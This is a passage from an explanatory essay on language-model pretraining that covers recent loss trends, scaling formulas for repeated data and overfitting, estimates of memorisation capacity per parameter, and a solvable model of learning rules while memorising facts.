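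*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the log-perplexity, or loss, of the company's pretrained base models on held-out code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical probability of the correct token therefore rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for that model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), from the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to these losses, leaving out an internal model. In this fit, the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster.

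Hoffmann's formula doesn't predict an acceleration like that if compute grows steadily. With the refitted constants, ten times the compute removes about a third of the gap between the loss and the irreducible loss E, so each tenfold increase brings a smaller improvement than the last. An acceleration would have to come from much faster growth in compute, from better data or methods that change the constants, or from a flaw in the measurement.

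There are arguments for each explanation. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the curve's shape is an artefact, but mentions that the held-out set is small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz also notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so most progress in that period came from later stages of training. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong commenter gw thinks that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the steep section is partly a delayed gain and may not continue. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training compute instead of date, which would help to separate these explanations.

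Kaplan (2026) responded in December with Anthropic's own curve, which also falls over time, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan adds that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and act as assistants. OpenAI measured its losses on held-out data, and its newer base models predict this unseen code better, so any extra capacity they have has not made them overfit in this sense.

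### Text read once and text read again

Part of the reason is that pretraining has traditionally used each piece of text once. The model predicts each batch of text before updating its parameters on it, so every prediction is a test on unseen text, and the average training loss tracks the true error as the model improves. Memorising text can't lower that average unless the same text appears again. Too little data still raises the error, as the term B/n^β shows, but this is because the model hasn't seen enough of the language, and adding parameters doesn't make it worse.

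This changes once the supply of good text runs short and the model reads it several times. Each full reading is called an epoch. Muennighoff and colleagues, in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), concluded that repeating text is worthwhile but brings diminishing returns. They replaced n in Hoffmann's formula with an effective amount of data. For u unique tokens read R times, it is

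u × (1 + c(1 − e^(−(R−1)/c)))

where c is a fitted constant. If c is 15, three extra epochs count as 2.7 epochs of fresh text, and no amount of repetition counts as more than 16 epochs in total.

The effective amount of data never falls as R rises, so the predicted loss never rises, but real losses can. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), models with 300 million parameters began to overfit after enough passes over the same 200 million tokens. Larger models didn't solve the problem, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million even after tuning. Muennighoff and colleagues had excluded most overfitting runs from their fit.

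Lovelace and colleagues added the missing term. After training hundreds of models on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, they proposed, in its simplest form,

loss = E + A/p^α + B/(uR)^β + P(R − 1)p/u

Repeated text counts in full towards the data term, but it also adds a penalty that grows with the number of parameters and shrinks with the amount of unique data, like σ²m/n in the bin model. With one epoch the penalty is zero and the formula reduces to Hoffmann's.

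They then trained the models that the rival formulas recommended for 500 million unique tokens and a budget of 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. Hoffmann's formula gave 700 million parameters and 10 epochs, Muennighoff's gave 950 million and 7, and Lovelace's most detailed formula gave 2.2 billion and only 3. Lovelace's model had the lowest perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss), at 17.7, compared with 20.4 for Hoffmann's and 19.3 for Muennighoff's. The remedy for overfitting here was therefore a larger model trained for fewer epochs. Raising the weight decay tenfold from its usual value also cut the fitted overfitting penalty by about 70%.

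Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition directly. For each repeated run, they found how much fresh text would have given the same loss. A token read a second time was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five epochs when the model had up to 20 training tokens per parameter, repeats included, and after about ten when it had 300. Compared with a run on entirely fresh text, the extra loss was close to

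0.0203 × ((R − 1)p/u)^1.07 bits per byte of text

For a model with 100 million parameters that reads a billion unique tokens five times, this is 0.008. With a tenth of the unique text, it is 0.09, almost 12 times as much. Of the runs that repeated data and could be checked, about a quarter ended with a higher loss than a run that stopped after the first epoch.

On a fixed corpus, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. It barely changed when the amount of unique text grew in proportion to model size.

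The two studies differ on how large a model a given corpus can support. For half a billion unique tokens, Chai and Xiong predict the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, beyond which any extra compute raises the loss within the range they tested. With the same amount of text, Lovelace and colleagues still saw gains at 2.2 billion parameters. They used different text and training settings, and their result on weight decay shows how much the settings matter. Chai and Xiong found that the order of the repeats also matters, since training on each portion of the corpus several times in a row, instead of spreading out the repeats, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte.

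### How many bits a model can memorise

A model can overfit a corpus by memorising it only if it has enough capacity to store it. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this capacity by training models on random data, which has no pattern to learn. A string of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possible ones, contains 704 bits of information. If a trained model needs only 500 more bits to reproduce the string, it has stored 204. As the number of training strings increased, the total stored rose and then levelled off at an amount proportional to the model's size, about 3.6 bits per parameter for models in the GPT family.

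With real text, the models memorised until this capacity was full. They then memorised particular examples less and began to generalise. Morris and colleagues call this "grokking", a word that usually describes a network that starts predicting well on new data long after it has fitted its training data. The change happens at about the point where test error peaks in double descent.

We can apply the figure to the runs above. At a loss of 1.97, each token carries about 2.8 bits, so Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens held about 4 trillion bits. Its 70 billion parameters could store about 250 billion bits, or 6% of that. The 300-million-parameter model that overfitted 200 million tokens could store about 1.1 billion bits. At roughly 4 bits per token, its corpus held 0.8 billion bits, so the model could store the entire corpus.

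Estimates of capacity per parameter vary. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares the 3.6 bits with an earlier estimate of about 2, measured on made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data test with a different family of transformers and found 0.78 bits, less than a quarter of the original 3.6, though capacity again grew linearly with the number of parameters. A parameter usually takes up 16 or 32 bits in a file, so these figures describe how much training stores in a given design, and none is a universal constant. At 0.78 bits per parameter, Chinchilla could store about 1.4% of its text, which strengthens the conclusion for text read once. But the small overfitted model would have had room for less than a third of its corpus, so repetition may hurt a model even when it can't store everything.

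### Rules and exceptions

A language model has to do some memorising. The past tense of "jump" follows a rule, but the model has to store "went" as the past tense of "go". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies a setting, simple enough to solve exactly, in which a learner must both learn a rule and memorise facts.

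The inputs are random points in d dimensions. With probability 1 − ε, a hidden linear rule determines an example's label. Otherwise, the example is a "fact", labelled by a coin flip. The learner isn't told which examples are facts. Farné and colleagues measure both its error on new inputs labelled by the rule and the share of facts it gets wrong when it sees them again.

The training data are identical to data from the rule with a share ε/2 of the labels flipped by noise, and only the test differs. Fitting those examples is part of the task if the test includes them, and at best harmless if it doesn't. Fitting them also lowers the true error when inputs recur, as words do. For example, remembering "went" lowers the error on new text because "go" will come up again.

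A linear model can't do both jobs well. If it learned the rule perfectly, it would get half of the facts wrong, since their labels are unrelated to the rule. Farné and colleagues compare it with networks that have one infinitely wide hidden layer with fixed random weights, using either ReLU units, which output zero below a threshold and rise in a straight line above it, or erf units, whose output follows an S-shaped curve. From their formulas for squared error, we can calculate the results for ε = 0.1 and about 2.2 examples per input dimension:

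| Learner | Error on new inputs | Facts wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, almost no penalty | 22.9% | 20% |
| Linear, best penalty for new inputs | 20.8% | 24% |
| Wide network with erf units, almost no penalty | 22.1% | 0% |
| Wide network with ReLU units, almost no penalty | 21.2% | 0% |

The best possible result on new inputs is 20.1%. The ReLU network comes within about one percentage point of that while memorizing every fact.

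These networks behave as if the similarity between two inputs were aρ + bρ², where ρ is 1 for an input compared with itself and close to zero for two different random inputs in many dimensions. For a new input compared with the training inputs, ρ² is negligible, so only the linear part, which represents the rule, affects the prediction. For a training input compared with itself, ρ² is 1, and the quadratic part can correct the rule's answer. The network therefore fits every training label, yet on new inputs it predicts exactly as a linear model with a ridge penalty of b/a would. The 10,000 irrelevant features in the example of harmless interpolation worked in the same way.

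The best penalty for the linear model in this case is 0.94. The ReLU network predicts better than the erf network because its ratio b/a is closer to this value, at 0.36 compared with 0.09. A network with a ratio of 0.94 would match the best linear model on new inputs and still remember all the facts. Spare capacity is therefore not enough, because the split between the two parts also has to suit the amount of noise and data.

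This model is far simpler than language because its rule is linear and each fact appears only once. Farné and colleagues also tried a version with CIFAR-10 photographs. Networks with fixed features still had to trade memorizing the facts against predicting new images, but deeper networks that learned their own features memorized the facts and predicted new images better. The theory doesn't yet explain how training produces such features.
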